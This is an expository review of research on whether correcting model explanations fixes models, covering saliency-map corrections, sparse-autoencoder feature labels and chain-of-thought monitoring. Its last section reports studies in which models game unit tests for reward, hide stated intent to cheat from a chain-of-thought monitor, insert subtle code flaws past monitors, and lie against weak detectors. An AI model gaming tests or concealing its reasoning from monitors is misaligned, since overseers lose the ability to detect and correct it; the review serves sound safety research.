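Ross and his co-authors state the assumption behind the method. If explanations faithfully describe how a network behaves, forcing them to match human knowledge should bring the behaviour into line too.

They tested this on handwritten digits with a grey square in one corner. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, but in the test images it was random. An ordinary network got 99.6% right in training and 55% in the test. When the researchers marked the squares as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, roughly what the same network achieves on digits without squares.

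In this case, correcting the explanation did correct the network. But the researchers knew where the cue was, it took up only a small patch, and the digit itself was a better cue for the network to use.

A network can also keep the penalty low while still using the cue. Suppose one of its units switches on when a metal marker is more than half as bright as usual. At full brightness, making the marker slightly brighter barely affects the unit, so the gradient is close to zero. But removing the marker would switch the unit off and could change the network's answer. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that gradients can be close to zero when the network is far from changing its answer.

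They also proposed a procedure for when nobody knows which pixels to mark. They train a network, mark the pixels it was most sensitive to, train another that has to avoid those pixels, and repeat. An expert then inspects the networks and picks the one with the best explanations. On the digits with grey squares, a single repetition restored normal accuracy. By the last round, however, some networks had started using the squares again, so the expert's choice would matter.

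### Better maps of chest X-rays

In *Saliency is a Possible Red Herring When Diagnosing Poor Generalization* (2019), Viviano, Simpson and colleagues tried such corrections on medical images. They expected networks with better maps to perform better on new data.

The experiments began with artificial images containing one or two crosses, which the network had to count. A box in one of the bottom corners indicated the right answer in training but the wrong one in the test. An uncorrected network relied entirely on the box and ranked the test images exactly backwards, with an AUC of 0. Corrections that moved the maps away from the box generally also improved the test results.

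Two other tasks used real chest X-rays. In one, the network had to detect an enlarged heart, and 90% of the sick patients in the training set came from one of two hospitals. In the other, it had to detect pneumonia, and 90% of the sick patients had been X-rayed from the same direction, either front to back or back to front. The test set reversed both patterns. For the heart task, the researchers drew a circular mask that excluded the edges of the film, where hospitals seemed to differ. For pneumonia, they used boxes that experts had drawn around the diseased areas.

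They compared five corrections:

- Masked training scrambles the pixels outside the marked region.
- ActDiff penalises differences between the network's internal activity on the full film and on the masked one.
- Adversarial training uses a second network that tries to tell full films from masked ones, and rewards the first network for fooling it.
- GradMask penalises the gradient of the gap between the two answers' scores outside the marked region.
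- The right-reasons penalty is the one in the formula above.

The table gives averages over ten random starting points. Overlap measures how well the brightest parts of a gradient map match the marked region, where 1 is a perfect match. The last row shows ordinary networks trained and tested on data in which neither the hospital nor the direction predicted disease.

| Training | Heart: test AUC | Heart: map overlap | Pneumonia: test AUC | Pneumonia: map overlap |
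|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Masked training | 0.77 | 0.38 | 0.56 | 0.07 |
| ActDiff | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.08 |
| Adversarial | 0.68 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| GradMask | 0.74 | 0.57 | 0.49 | 0.17 |
| Right-reasons penalty | 0.57 | 0.38 | 0.21 | 0.11 |
| No correction, balanced data | 0.93 | 0.48 | 0.76 | 0.17 |

For pneumonia, a developer choosing by the maps would have picked GradMask, whose maps had the same overlap as those of the network trained on balanced data. But GradMask's AUC was no better than guessing. ActDiff did best in the test, although its maps were slightly worse than those of the uncorrected network.

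In the heart task, GradMask and ActDiff improved both the maps and the test results, but by very different amounts. GradMask's maps matched the marked region better than those of the network trained on balanced data, but it closed only 0.04 of the 0.23 AUC gap between the uncorrected network and the balanced one. On balanced data, where there was no such fault to correct, GradMask still raised overlap with the marked region from 0.48 to 0.55 but barely changed the AUC.

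Masked training had the opposite effect. It gave the best test results on the heart task, but its maps were slightly worse than those of a network trained without correction. Even on the artificial images, the masked network's maps still highlighted the box, although the network could not have learned from it.

One reason for the mismatch is that the middle of an X-ray also contains clues about which hospital it came from. Viviano and colleagues note that their methods can't remove misleading cues inside the marked region. They also warn that their datasets were small and that the differences between training and test data were extreme.

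The poor results of the right-reasons penalty may have a more technical cause. With two possible answers, the derivative in its formula equals (1 − 2p) times the derivative of the gap between their scores, where p is the probability of the first answer. The penalty therefore disappears when p is one half, which is when a marked pixel could most easily change the decision. GradMask avoids this weakness by penalising changes in the gap itself.

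### Random highlights that worked as well

An improvement in test results doesn't prove that the corrected explanation caused it. In visual question answering, a system answers questions about pictures, but it can often guess from the question alone, for instance by answering "yellow" when asked the colour of a banana. Researchers use the VQA-CPv2 dataset to expose such guessing, because its common answers differ between training and test. Two methods, HINT and SCR, train the network to be most sensitive to the parts of the picture that people consider relevant, and both raised accuracy on this dataset considerably.

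In *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020) repeated the training with deliberately bad highlights. In one version they reversed the human importance scores, so the network learned to focus on irrelevant regions, and in another they used random scores.

| Highlights used in training | HINT: test accuracy | SCR: test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40.1% | 40.1% |
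| Human | 48.2% | 49.1% |
| Reversed | 48.0% | 49.2% |
| Random, fixed throughout | 48.1% | 49.1% |
| Random, redrawn on every pass through the data | 48.1% | 49.2% |

Bad highlights helped as much as good ones, with no statistically significant differences between them. The researchers suggest that any such penalty disturbs training enough to make the network forget which answers are common. In support of this, they replaced the highlights with a penalty that pushed the scores of all answers, right or wrong, towards zero. With this penalty applied to just 1% of the training data, the network reached 48.9%.

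The human highlights improved the maps somewhat more than the bad highlights did. But only 30% of HINT's correct answers and 20% of SCR's depended most on one of the three most relevant regions. Someone who compared the human-guided networks only with the original network would have seen both better maps and better accuracy, and could easily have concluded that one caused the other.

Reich and Schultz (2024), in *Uncovering the Full Potential of Visual Grounding Methods in VQA*, partly defend such methods. These systems work from a summary of each picture, which often lacks the information that the highlights are supposed to point to. When Reich and Schultz corrected for this, the methods could be much more effective. So the earlier failure may be due as much to poor image data as to the idea of guiding a network with highlights.

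### When human highlights help

*VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) introduced a method that does depend on good highlights. It trains the network to answer correctly from the important regions alone, to give low-confidence answers when shown only unimportant ones, to be insensitive to the unimportant regions, and to produce maps that resemble the human highlights. On computer-generated scenes with a shifted mix of answers, the method raised accuracy from 36.8% to 43.8%, but using random highlights lowered it to 33.3%. Two datasets of photographs showed the same pattern with smaller gains.

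Human knowledge about relevant regions can therefore correct some faults, but the maps were a poor guide to how well the correction had worked. Ying and colleagues measured plausibility as the correlation between the network's ranking of regions and the human ranking. The full method gave the best accuracy but lower plausibility than the uncorrected network (0.23 compared with 0.29). Training only for human-like maps raised plausibility to 0.37 but raised accuracy to only 41.6%.

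They then examined four million predictions, using computed tests of whether each explanation was faithful, meaning that the highlighted regions drove the answer. Among the most faithful explanations, the most plausible accompanied correct answers about 90% of the time and the least plausible about 12.5%. Among unfaithful explanations, plausibility had almost no relationship with accuracy. These are correlations, but they fit the idea that a sensible-looking map is a sign of a correct answer only if it is also faithful, which a developer can't tell by looking.

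Maps didn't help predict which networks would be accurate on the shifted data, either. A network's ordinary test accuracy had a correlation of 0.863 with its accuracy on the shifted data. With measures of plausibility and faithfulness added as predictors, the correlation was 0.861.

Studies of text have found that training on human highlights can make explanations more faithful, though not reliably. In *Fine-grained Sentiment Analysis with Faithful Attention*, Zhong, Shao and McKeown (2019) trained a network's attention to match the words people had highlighted as showing one party's attitude toward, or effect on, another. They counted how many words a reader would have to check, in descending order of attention, before reaching the one that most influenced the network.

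On GFBF, a collection of texts whose highlights averaged fewer than two words, this number fell from about eight to about two. On MPQA, a collection with longer highlights, a reader still needed about 17 checks after training, which was worse than searching at random. Accuracy rose on both, from 80.4% to 88.7% on GFBF and from 62.4% to 68.7% on MPQA. People also preferred the trained attention on MPQA, choosing it in 34.7% of comparisons and the untrained version in 18.0%, with the rest tied. A developer working on MPQA would have seen better accuracy and more convincing explanations, but the attention would still have misled her about which words mattered.

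More convincing explanations could also make mistakes harder to spot. In *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?*, Strout, Zhang and Mooney (2019) compared two film-review classifiers, one trained on human highlights and one trained without them, and found that people preferred the sentences picked out by the first. On reviews that both classifiers got wrong, the first classifier's sentences tended to support the wrong verdict, while the second's more often supported the right one. The sample was too small for a firm conclusion. Sentences that support a wrong verdict would help a developer find the error if they caused it, but if they only made the verdict look justified, they would reassure her that it was correct.

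Developers can train for faithfulness and plausibility together. Ghasemi Madani and Minervini (2023) did this in *REFER* with a network that decides whether one sentence follows from another. The overlap between its highlights and human ones rose from 0.25 to 0.79 on a scale up to 1. Removing the highlighted words also hurt the network's predictions more than before, and keeping only those words hurt them less, so the highlights had become more faithful by both measures.

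But the network was no better at avoiding shortcuts. One test, HANS, consists of sentence pairs that networks tend to get wrong if they rely on shared words instead of meaning, such as "The judge was thanked by the lawyer" and "The judge thanked the lawyer". Accuracy on HANS was 67.1% without the extra training and 66.1% with it. A highlight on "judge" and "thanked" shows that those words mattered but not how the network used them, so it can be faithful whether the network uses the sentence's meaning or just matches words.

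### Correction since 2025

More recent work has tried to correct networks without relying on ordinary saliency maps. *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution* (Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla, 2025) argues that these maps are too unreliable to train on. Its method also requires the explanation to be robust, and it reduced test errors by 20% compared with the best earlier methods. This suggests that with a better explanation method, correcting the explanation can correct the model more often.

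*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) makes a more basic objection, that penalising a network for wrong reasons doesn't necessarily teach it the right ones. According to the paper, if developers know about a misleading cue, removing it from the data and retraining is simpler and more effective. That works for a grey square but is harder when a scanner leaves traces throughout the image.

Other methods let developers remove concepts rather than pixels. A concept bottleneck model scores an input on a list of concepts, then bases its answer on those scores. In *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025), computer science graduate students marked concepts as spurious in six sessions, as the first step towards removing them and retraining the model. This is close to the inspection loop, except that users can reject only concepts they recognise as wrong.

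Researchers can also penalise a network for relying on a cue internally, but the cue may come back in another form. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) studies this with a mathematical model and with real networks. One task uses pictures of birds where the background tends to indicate the type of bird, and another concerns language models that flatter their users. The researchers found the direction in the network's internal activity that separated inputs with the cue from inputs without it, then penalised the network for relying on that direction. The mathematical model predicts that the network will rebuild the cue in directions the penalty doesn't cover.

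In the flattery experiment, a new component grew from zero but stayed smaller than the original. A developer who kept checking only the original direction could miss the part that had moved. This is the kind of cosmetic fix the pessimists predict, but it arose under a penalty applied throughout training, not from occasional inspection.

### Whether people notice the fault

A developer has to notice that something is wrong with a map before she can correct it. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues trained a network to tell birds from dogs using images in which every bird appeared against the sky and every dog against a bamboo forest. The network learned to use the backgrounds, and the maps correctly highlighted them.

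The researchers also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a sound dog-breed classifier and several faulty ones, and to rate from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend each one for sale. For three kinds of map, the median ratings were 4, 4 and 3 for the sound classifier and 2, 2 and 3 for one that relied on backgrounds. Most people noticed that the faulty classifier's maps highlighted the wrong part of the picture, but some recommended it anyway. Participants rejected classifiers with other faults more firmly, mainly because they could see that the answers were wrong. Laypeople might not reject such classifiers for X-rays, because they can't easily check the answers.

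These maps at least showed the background. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) studied cues that the developer doesn't already suspect. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to one class of training images. To confirm that a network relied on the cue, they added it to images that the network had placed in other classes and checked that at least 85% of them switched to the cue's class.

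The maps could reveal a visible tag if the developer looked at images that contained it. They were much worse at revealing the blurred background. They also gave false alarms, often highlighting the tag even for networks that did not rely on it.

In an accompanying study of 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, some participants received a warning about possible misleading cues. Without explanations, the median rating of a faulty network was 4 out of 5. Among people without a warning, each of the three kinds of explanation lowered it only to 3. Among those with a warning, one kind, TCAV, lowered it to 2. TCAV measures how much a network depends on a concept the user has specified, so it works best for someone who already has a suspicion.

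*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic, arguing that some explanations may reveal unknown cues. But the paper is about how to score explanation methods, and a method's explanations could contain the necessary information without a person noticing it.

People may also learn to steer a model without understanding it. In *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021), 173 participants tried to guess a model's predictions about reviews, then edited the reviews to lower its confidence. None of the explanations helped them guess the predictions, but some, including overall summaries of the words the model relied on, helped them lower its confidence. By analogy, a developer might learn which changes produce a cleaner map without learning why.

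### When a corrected map is evidence

Training a network to correct its map makes the map weaker evidence that the network itself is fixed, because networks that still have the fault also learn to produce clean maps. Cropping can weaken the evidence even more, because a map can't highlight a metal marker that the X-ray team has cut out of the image.

If the team balances the pneumonia rates at the two hospitals, leaves the marker in the films, and trains a new network, maps that no longer highlight the marker are better evidence that the network isn't using it. Balancing the rates stops the marker from predicting pneumonia without altering the map directly. Even then, the map can't show whether the network is responding to pneumonia or to scanner texture in the same patch of lung.

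To find out whether the network still relies on the cue, the team needs to test it on cases where the cue and the correct answer disagree. *UNMASK* (2026) does this for text classifiers. It collects examples that contain a suspected cue but don't have the label the cue suggests, and checks whether the classifier assigns that label more often than it does when the cue is absent. The X-ray team could do the same with healthy patients. If its network reports pneumonia in 30% of healthy films from the high-pneumonia hospital and in 8% of comparable films from the other, the network probably still relies on something about the hospital, even if every map highlights the lungs.

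## Does a sensible feature label show what a feature does?

A saliency map can show a developer where in an X-ray a network found something, but not what it found. Feature labels are meant to fill that gap by describing a network's internal activity in words. Developers judge a label by whether it makes sense and whether it predicts when the feature will be active.

### From internal activity to a phrase

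When a language model reads a word, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers called an activation. A single entry, often called a neuron, tends to respond to several unrelated things. One hypothesis is that the model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction (a particular combination of entries), and that only a few concepts are present at once.

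A sparse autoencoder is a separate small network that tries to recover these directions. It approximates an activation x by a weighted sum:

x̂ = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ

Each d is a direction, or feature, and each z measures how active that feature is. Training chooses the features to minimise:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σⱼ |zⱼ|

The first term penalises inaccurate approximations, and the second penalises using many features at once. The full set of features is called a dictionary. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) used a dictionary of 73,728 features for a layer with 2,304 neurons.

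*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that nothing in this training makes the features understandable. Someone therefore has to label them afterwards, using the passages that activate them most. The research group EleutherAI estimated that using a language model to label 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost about $1,300, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

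To score a label, researchers give it to another language model along with some passages. In a test called detection, the scoring model picks out the passages that should activate the feature. In fuzzing, it sees passages with certain words marked and judges whether those words are the ones that should activate the feature. The score is an AUC, so random guessing would score about 0.5.

One of the many labelled features in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) comes from the earliest layer studied in Pythia-6.9b, an openly available language model. The three passages that activate it most strongly mention a journal of cyber security, an "Advanced Security Practitioner" certificate and a recruiter for cyber security jobs. A developer who saw only these passages would probably label the feature "cyber security".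 But the label written by a language model also mentions "oz", as in ounces. None of the three passages contains "oz", so the feature apparently responds to other text too. Deleting "oz" would make the label look more sensible but probably make it less accurate.

### One neuron, three meanings

A label can also depend on which texts the researcher searches. In BERT, an earlier language model from Google, the Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences began with the date of an event. In novels, the top sentences described characters taking things out of briefcases, pockets and coats. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) found that many neurons behaved like this, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron across four datasets.

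Pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sentences had been chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in the top-activating sentences for 80% of neurons and 82% of random directions through BERT's activations, but in only 14% of sets of random sentences. A pattern in the top-activating sentences is therefore weak evidence that a neuron or direction has a special role in the network.

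This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to share a topic. Each dataset also occupies its own region of activation space, so the topic changes with the dataset. The annotators contributed too, since some saw patterns much more readily than others. One reported 0.56 patterns per direction and another 1.6.

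BERT does have some directions with a stable meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs within a single dataset, but for only 1.9% in all four datasets, which is still well above what chance would produce. A developer who wrote a label using one dataset and tested it on another would have a good chance of noticing if the pattern didn't hold.

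*Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) applied two stricter tests. Suppose a neuron is labelled as representing colours. The first test checks whether the neuron is active for every text that mentions a colour and for no others. The second checks whether the neuron causally affects how the model handles colour. For example, a researcher could replace the neuron's activity during a sentence about a red car with its activity during one about a blue car, then check whether the model's answer about the colour changes.

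GPT-4 wrote the labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. Even the most confident labels had high error rates, and the neurons had little or no causal effect on the concepts named. A weak causal effect doesn't by itself show that a label misdescribes when a neuron is active. If a network spreads its representation of colour over many neurons, changing one may do very little. Huang and colleagues question whether single neurons are the right thing to label, and sparse autoencoders are an attempt to find better units to label.

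### Labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on versions of Pythia whose weights they replaced with random numbers, then labelled and scored the features as usual. One version kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that stand for each token (a word or piece of a word) as it enters the network, and another had only random weights. As a control, they ran the trained network but replaced each token with fresh random noise every time it occurred, so that no feature could respond consistently to any word.

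For Pythia-6.9b, the scores from trained and random networks overlapped, while the control stayed near chance. For each version, the table averages the 16 features that Heap and colleagues print in detail, two from each of eight layers. Spread measures how widely a feature's activity is distributed across tokens, where 0 means all of it falls on a single token.

| Version of Pythia-6.9b | Label score, all layers | Label score, last two layers | Spread, first two layers | Spread, last two layers |
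|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 0.85 | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.52 |
| Random weights, trained embeddings | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| Everything random | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Control | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.57 | 0.51 |

The sample is small, but the spread in the last two layers shows a difference between the trained and random networks that isn't visible in the overall label scores. The trained network's features respond to a wider range of tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represent more abstract ideas, while the random networks' features mostly still respond to one or a few tokens.

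One feature from the fully random network is labelled "an organization, group or location where people gather", sometimes for children. Its strongest passages include one about the National Association of Professional Women honouring Ethel Phelan, one about Ethelwald of Deira, and a web address beginning "theluckyelephant". They share the letters "thel". The labelling model may have been misled because the women's association appears in several of the passages, much as a pneumonia detector can be misled by a hospital marker. The label still scored 0.937, possibly because the scoring model could use the same coincidence. By contrast, the label for one late feature of the trained network scored only 0.713. It describes short fragments of words, although the feature's five strongest passages all concern the company Procter & Gamble.

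Heap and colleagues conclude that high average scores don't show that an autoencoder has found anything the network learned, but not that the features of trained networks are meaningless. They suggest that language already contains sparse patterns, which a random network may preserve or even strengthen. The scores separated trained from random networks better in the smallest models.

Participants in an online discussion, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update*, thought the problem lay mainly in the scoring, because features that respond to a single token are the easiest to label and random networks have plenty of them. They also pointed to a 2023 test in which Anthropic examined a one-layer model with random weights. Anthropic found many single-token features, such as "span" and "nature", but couldn't find interpretations of the others that made much sense. This argument is a better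 defense of sparse autoencoders than of label scores, because it implies that an uninteresting feature can get an excellent score.

Korznikov and colleagues instead used a trained network and made the autoencoder partly random. In some versions, they fixed its directions at random values or kept them close to random starting points. In others, they randomized and froze the part that decides when each feature is active. On the language model Gemma-2-2B, these restricted autoencoders did about as well as ordinary ones on label scores (0.87 vs. 0.90) and on a test of editing the model's knowledge (0.73 vs. 0.72). However, the directions kept "close to random" could turn by up to 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning.

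They also made artificial activations from 3,200 known features and checked how many the autoencoders recovered. When some features were much more common than others, three of the four autoencoder designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations but found only 7% to 9% of the features. The fourth design found 43%, and it found nearly all of them when every feature was equally common. The artificial features had no meanings to label, but the experiment shows that an autoencoder can approximate a network's activity well using largely the wrong features.

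### Testing features against artificial copies

A developer can test statistically which features carry information about a task, but a large dictionary makes false positives likely. If none of 32,768 features were related to whether a film review was positive, a test with a 5% false-positive rate would still pick out about 1,600 of them. In a small demonstration in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, parts of the activity of a completely random BERT appeared to correlate with whether film reviews were positive until the analyst corrected for the number of comparisons.

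Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, addressed this with a method called Model-X knockoffs. It creates an artificial copy of each feature, which has the same pattern of correlations with the other features but adds no information about the verdict. A statistical model then predicts the verdict from the features and copies together, giving each a coefficient β. A feature's statistic is:

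W = |β of the feature| − |β of its copy|

A feature with no information of its own is as likely to lose to its copy as to beat it. The number of features that lose by a given margin therefore gives an estimate of how many have beaten their copies by that margin through luck. Enkhbayar kept features with W of at least t, choosing the smallest t for which:

(1 + number with W ≤ −t) ÷ (number with W ≥ t) ≤ 0.1

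The data were 4,096 sentences from film reviews and the 512 most active features from one layer of Pythia-70M. With t at 0.158, the method kept 129 features, about a quarter. At most 11 features can have lost to their copies by that margin, because more would have pushed the ratio above 0.1. If the assumptions hold, false discoveries should average at most 10% of the selected features.

The test doesn't establish that the other 75% are noise or spurious correlations, which is how Enkhbayar describes them. Some of the 383 rejected features may represent things unrelated to a film's merits, and others may carry information that overlaps with a selected feature. The guarantee also relies on approximating the features' activity with bell curves, although many are inactive most of the time. The test measures association with the verdicts, so a feature that passes may have no effect on what the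 language model does. It also doesn't involve the labels, so the label of a feature that passes could still be misleading.

### Training a model to describe activations

Some researchers have replaced the dictionary with ordinary language. A natural language autoencoder has two parts, both built from the language model under study. One turns an activation into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from that description alone. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes training one on activations from layer 24 of Qwen3-8B, with higher rewards for closer reconstructions. *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) notes that the reconstruction lets researchers assess how much of the activation the text retains.

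The reward doesn't depend on whether anyone finds the description convincing, which is an advantage for the inspection loop. But researchers first have the language model Claude summarize the preceding text and train both parts on its summaries, because the later training is otherwise unstable. So the descriptions start out sounding like sensible summaries. A good summary may also help the second part recreate the activation, even if it contains no information about what the network does next.

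The describing model may also guess. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) acknowledges that this model starts as a copy of the one it describes, so it has the same background knowledge. If an activation represents Paris, the description might mention the Eiffel Tower because the two usually go together, whether or not the activation also represents the tower. The paper did not separate what comes from the activation and what comes from background knowledge.

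Researchers can test these descriptions on information they know is there. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* tests whether the descriptions reveal an essay writer's native language, and compares them with asking the model directly. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) used models that other researchers had trained to conceal a secret word. Descriptions of how these models' activations differed from the original model's revealed the word in most cases.

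The same work found that when researchers combined activations in the style of "king minus man plus woman", the descriptions mostly named the result and rarely mentioned the subtracted word. A description can therefore contain real information and still leave out part of what produced the activation. The method was also worse than the best existing techniques at detecting models in which narrow training had caused broader misbehaviour.

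### Where a preference for sensible labels could act

These studies measure how misleading labels can be, but not how often developers prefer features, wordings or dictionaries because they read well. Such preferences are likely, given how much choice developers have. They would change the analysis but not the network, as with the circuits that Mahale studied.

A developer can display only a few of a dictionary's many thousands of features. In the BERT study, both annotators found a pattern in 14% of sets of random sentences. At that rate, someone who looked at 20 meaningless sets would have a 95% chance of finding a pattern in at least one. Enkhbayar writes that researchers habitually pick out features that "look interpretable", but gives no figures. Ranking features by label score would not solve the problem. In the last two layers of Heap and colleagues' printed sample, this ranking would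 tend to put single-token features from a random network ahead of the trained network's features.

Rewriting labels is also a form of selection. Heap and colleagues describe an automated system that writes several labels for each feature, then trains a smaller labelling model on the ones that score best. The scores are based on predictive accuracy rather than appearance, so this selection could make labels more faithful, but the "thel" feature shows that a wrong label can also score well. A person who shortens "security, and sometimes oz" to "cyber security" may be selecting purely for appearance.

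Developers also choose the size of the dictionary and how many features can be active at once. The commentary *Methodological disaster zone* discusses the complaint that training sparse autoencoders is more art than science. Heap and colleagues tried a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, instead of their usual 64 times as many, and allowed only 4 features to be active at once instead of 32. This dictionary approximated the network's activity noticeably worse, but its label scores were similar. A developer who kept it because its features looked sensible couldn't tell from those scores that it was a worse approximation.

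Other measures may not show which of two dictionaries is better either. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin audited a standard set of tests for autoencoders and found two of them unfit for use and the rest noisier than expected. When the scores don't clearly favour one dictionary, a developer may well choose the one whose labels make more sense to her. That does little harm until she acts on a label, for instance by switching off a feature called "hospital marker" and assuming the network can no longer recognise the hospital.

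## What deliberate pressure does to written reasoning

Unlike a saliency map or a feature label, a chain of thought comes from the model itself. Training can therefore change the explanation directly, with or without changing the process behind the answer.

People also read chains of thought to catch a model misbehaving. Monitorability is how well a reader of the chain of thought can predict or detect what the model does. Reasoning can leave out much of what drove an answer and still be useful for monitoring, as long as it reveals the misbehaviour.

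### Penalising stated intent to cheat

Mowshowitz's account of how training finds its solutions is based on an experiment in OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025). OpenAI gave a model partly finished software projects and rewarded it for making all the unit tests pass. Unit tests are short programs that check whether code does what it should. The model could earn the reward by finishing the software or by subverting the tests. A second model, GPT-4o, checked for cheating. It caught far more cheating when it could read the first model's chain of thought as well as its actions, because the reasoning often openly stated the plan to cheat.

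OpenAI then trained a model, lowering its reward whenever the monitor flagged its reasoning. This model cheated less and completed more tasks honestly than one trained without the penalty, but the monitor missed almost all of the cheating that remained.

The penalty had both effects that Yudkowsky had predicted. A team that watched only the monitor's flags would have thought cheating had nearly stopped. OpenAI advises developers not to put strong pressure on reasoning. It accepts that light pressure can improve a model, but warns that developers will struggle to tell when the model has begun to hide its intent.

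One objection is that the monitor read only the model's reasoning during the penalised training, not its actions. OpenAI chose this setup to study pressure on the reasoning in isolation, and acknowledges that the kind of cheating it observed was possible only because the monitor couldn't see the actions. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* cites Josh Levy's argument that this made concealment the easiest solution, because the model only had to change its words. If the monitor had also seen the code, honest work might have been easier than hiding the cheating in both places.

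The same essay describes an Anthropic experiment that partly supports Levy. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 3.7 to insert subtle flaws into code without alerting a monitor. Reasoning helped the model do this when there was only one monitor, whether that monitor saw the final code or both the reasoning and the code. Reasoning no longer helped when Anthropic trained the model against both monitors at once.

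The quality of the detector matters too. In another experiment described in the essay, FAR.AI used detectors to find lies from a model's internal activity instead of its reasoning. When a detector caught fewer than about 70% of lies, the trained models lied more than 85% of the time. They lied less than 25% of the time when the detector caught more than about 80%, or when training kept them close to their honest starting point.

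### Repairing the tasks instead

OpenAI also reports responding to cheating without penalising the reasoning. The model discovered two cheats that worked in nearly all of its training environments. Each time the team noticed one, it fixed the bugs that made the cheat possible, and the rate of cheating eventually fell sharply.

In this documented inspection loop, the developers changed the tasks so that cheating no longer earned reward, regardless of what the model wrote. Penalizing the written reasoning instead would let a model that doesn't mention the cheat earn as much reward from it as before.

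Some invented numbers show the difference. Suppose an honest attempt passes the tests 40% of the time, a cheat passes them 90% of the time, and passing earns 1 point. A monitor flags every cheat that the reasoning mentions, and each flag costs 0.7 points. The average rewards are:

| Training | Honest attempt | Cheating openly | Cheating silently |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.40 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
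| Penalty, monitor reads only the reasoning | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.90 |
| Penalty, monitor also catches 80% of silent cheats | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.34 |
| No penalty, tasks repaired | 0.40 | 0 | 0 |

When a monitor reads only the reasoning, silent cheating earns the most reward. If the monitor also catches 80% of silent cheats, honesty earns the most, but if it caught only 70%, silent cheating would earn 0.41, again slightly more than honesty. Repairing the tasks makes honesty earn the most without rewarding one wording over another.

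Discarding the attempts that a monitor flags differs from MacDermott's rejection in that here the same model keeps learning from the remaining attempts. Those include the silent cheats, which still earn full reward.

Repairs are also limited to the flaws developers know about, and *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warned that repeated repairs might leave behind the flaws that models exploit without mentioning them. OpenAI's chart of the two cheats shows only cheating that a monitor caught, so it can't rule this out. But concealment is unlikely to explain the fall in detected cheating after each repair, because the team had removed the bug and had not rewarded the model for keeping quiet about it.

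### When the two rewards conflict

Other experiments have put pressure on reasoning without making it less informative. Kaufmann, Lindner and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting When RL Training Breaks Chain of Thought*, offer a way to predict which outcome to expect. They divide the reward into two parts:

total reward = reward for the final output + reward for the chain of thought

The output reward is based only on results, such as whether the tests pass, and it shapes the computation that produces them. The reward for the chain of thought is based only on the text. The prediction depends on whether a text that scores well can also describe the computation that gets good results.

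The rewards for a model's output and its written reasoning conflict when the model can't earn both while describing its computation accurately. In OpenAI's experiment, cheating often earned the most reward, but reasoning that described the cheat lost points. Kaufmann and colleagues expect this kind of pressure to make the written reasoning stop matching the computation.

The rewards are independent, or "orthogonal", if some high-scoring text can still describe the computation. Kaufmann and colleagues give the example of rewarding a model for reasoning in capital letters. The model can still write, in capitals, that it is about to cheat, so a reader learns as much as before.

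Finally, the rewards are aligned if writing a high-scoring text forces the model to do work that also improves its results. For example, a developer might reward each logically sound step in a derivation. To write sound steps, the model has to work through the problem, which makes a correct answer more likely. Kaufmann and colleagues predict that aligned rewards will make the reasoning more informative.

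The predictions were tested on two tasks. In one, the model inserted a hidden weakness into code, and a monitor looked for reasoning about it. In the other, the model had to track a series of coin flips and report the final state. Monitorability fell sharply when the rewards conflicted and stayed high when they were independent or aligned.

The coin-flip task included a less obvious conflict. A penalty discouraged long reasoning, but the model needed its written steps to keep track of the coin. It used abbreviations to save space, so a reader could no longer tell for certain what it was working out, even though nobody had asked it to conceal anything.

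Conflicting rewards were also much harder to train on than the others. Kaufmann and colleagues think this is because language models have a strong tendency to write down the steps they use, and only strong pressure overcomes it. This could explain why some earlier experiments found no concealment even though they rewarded it.

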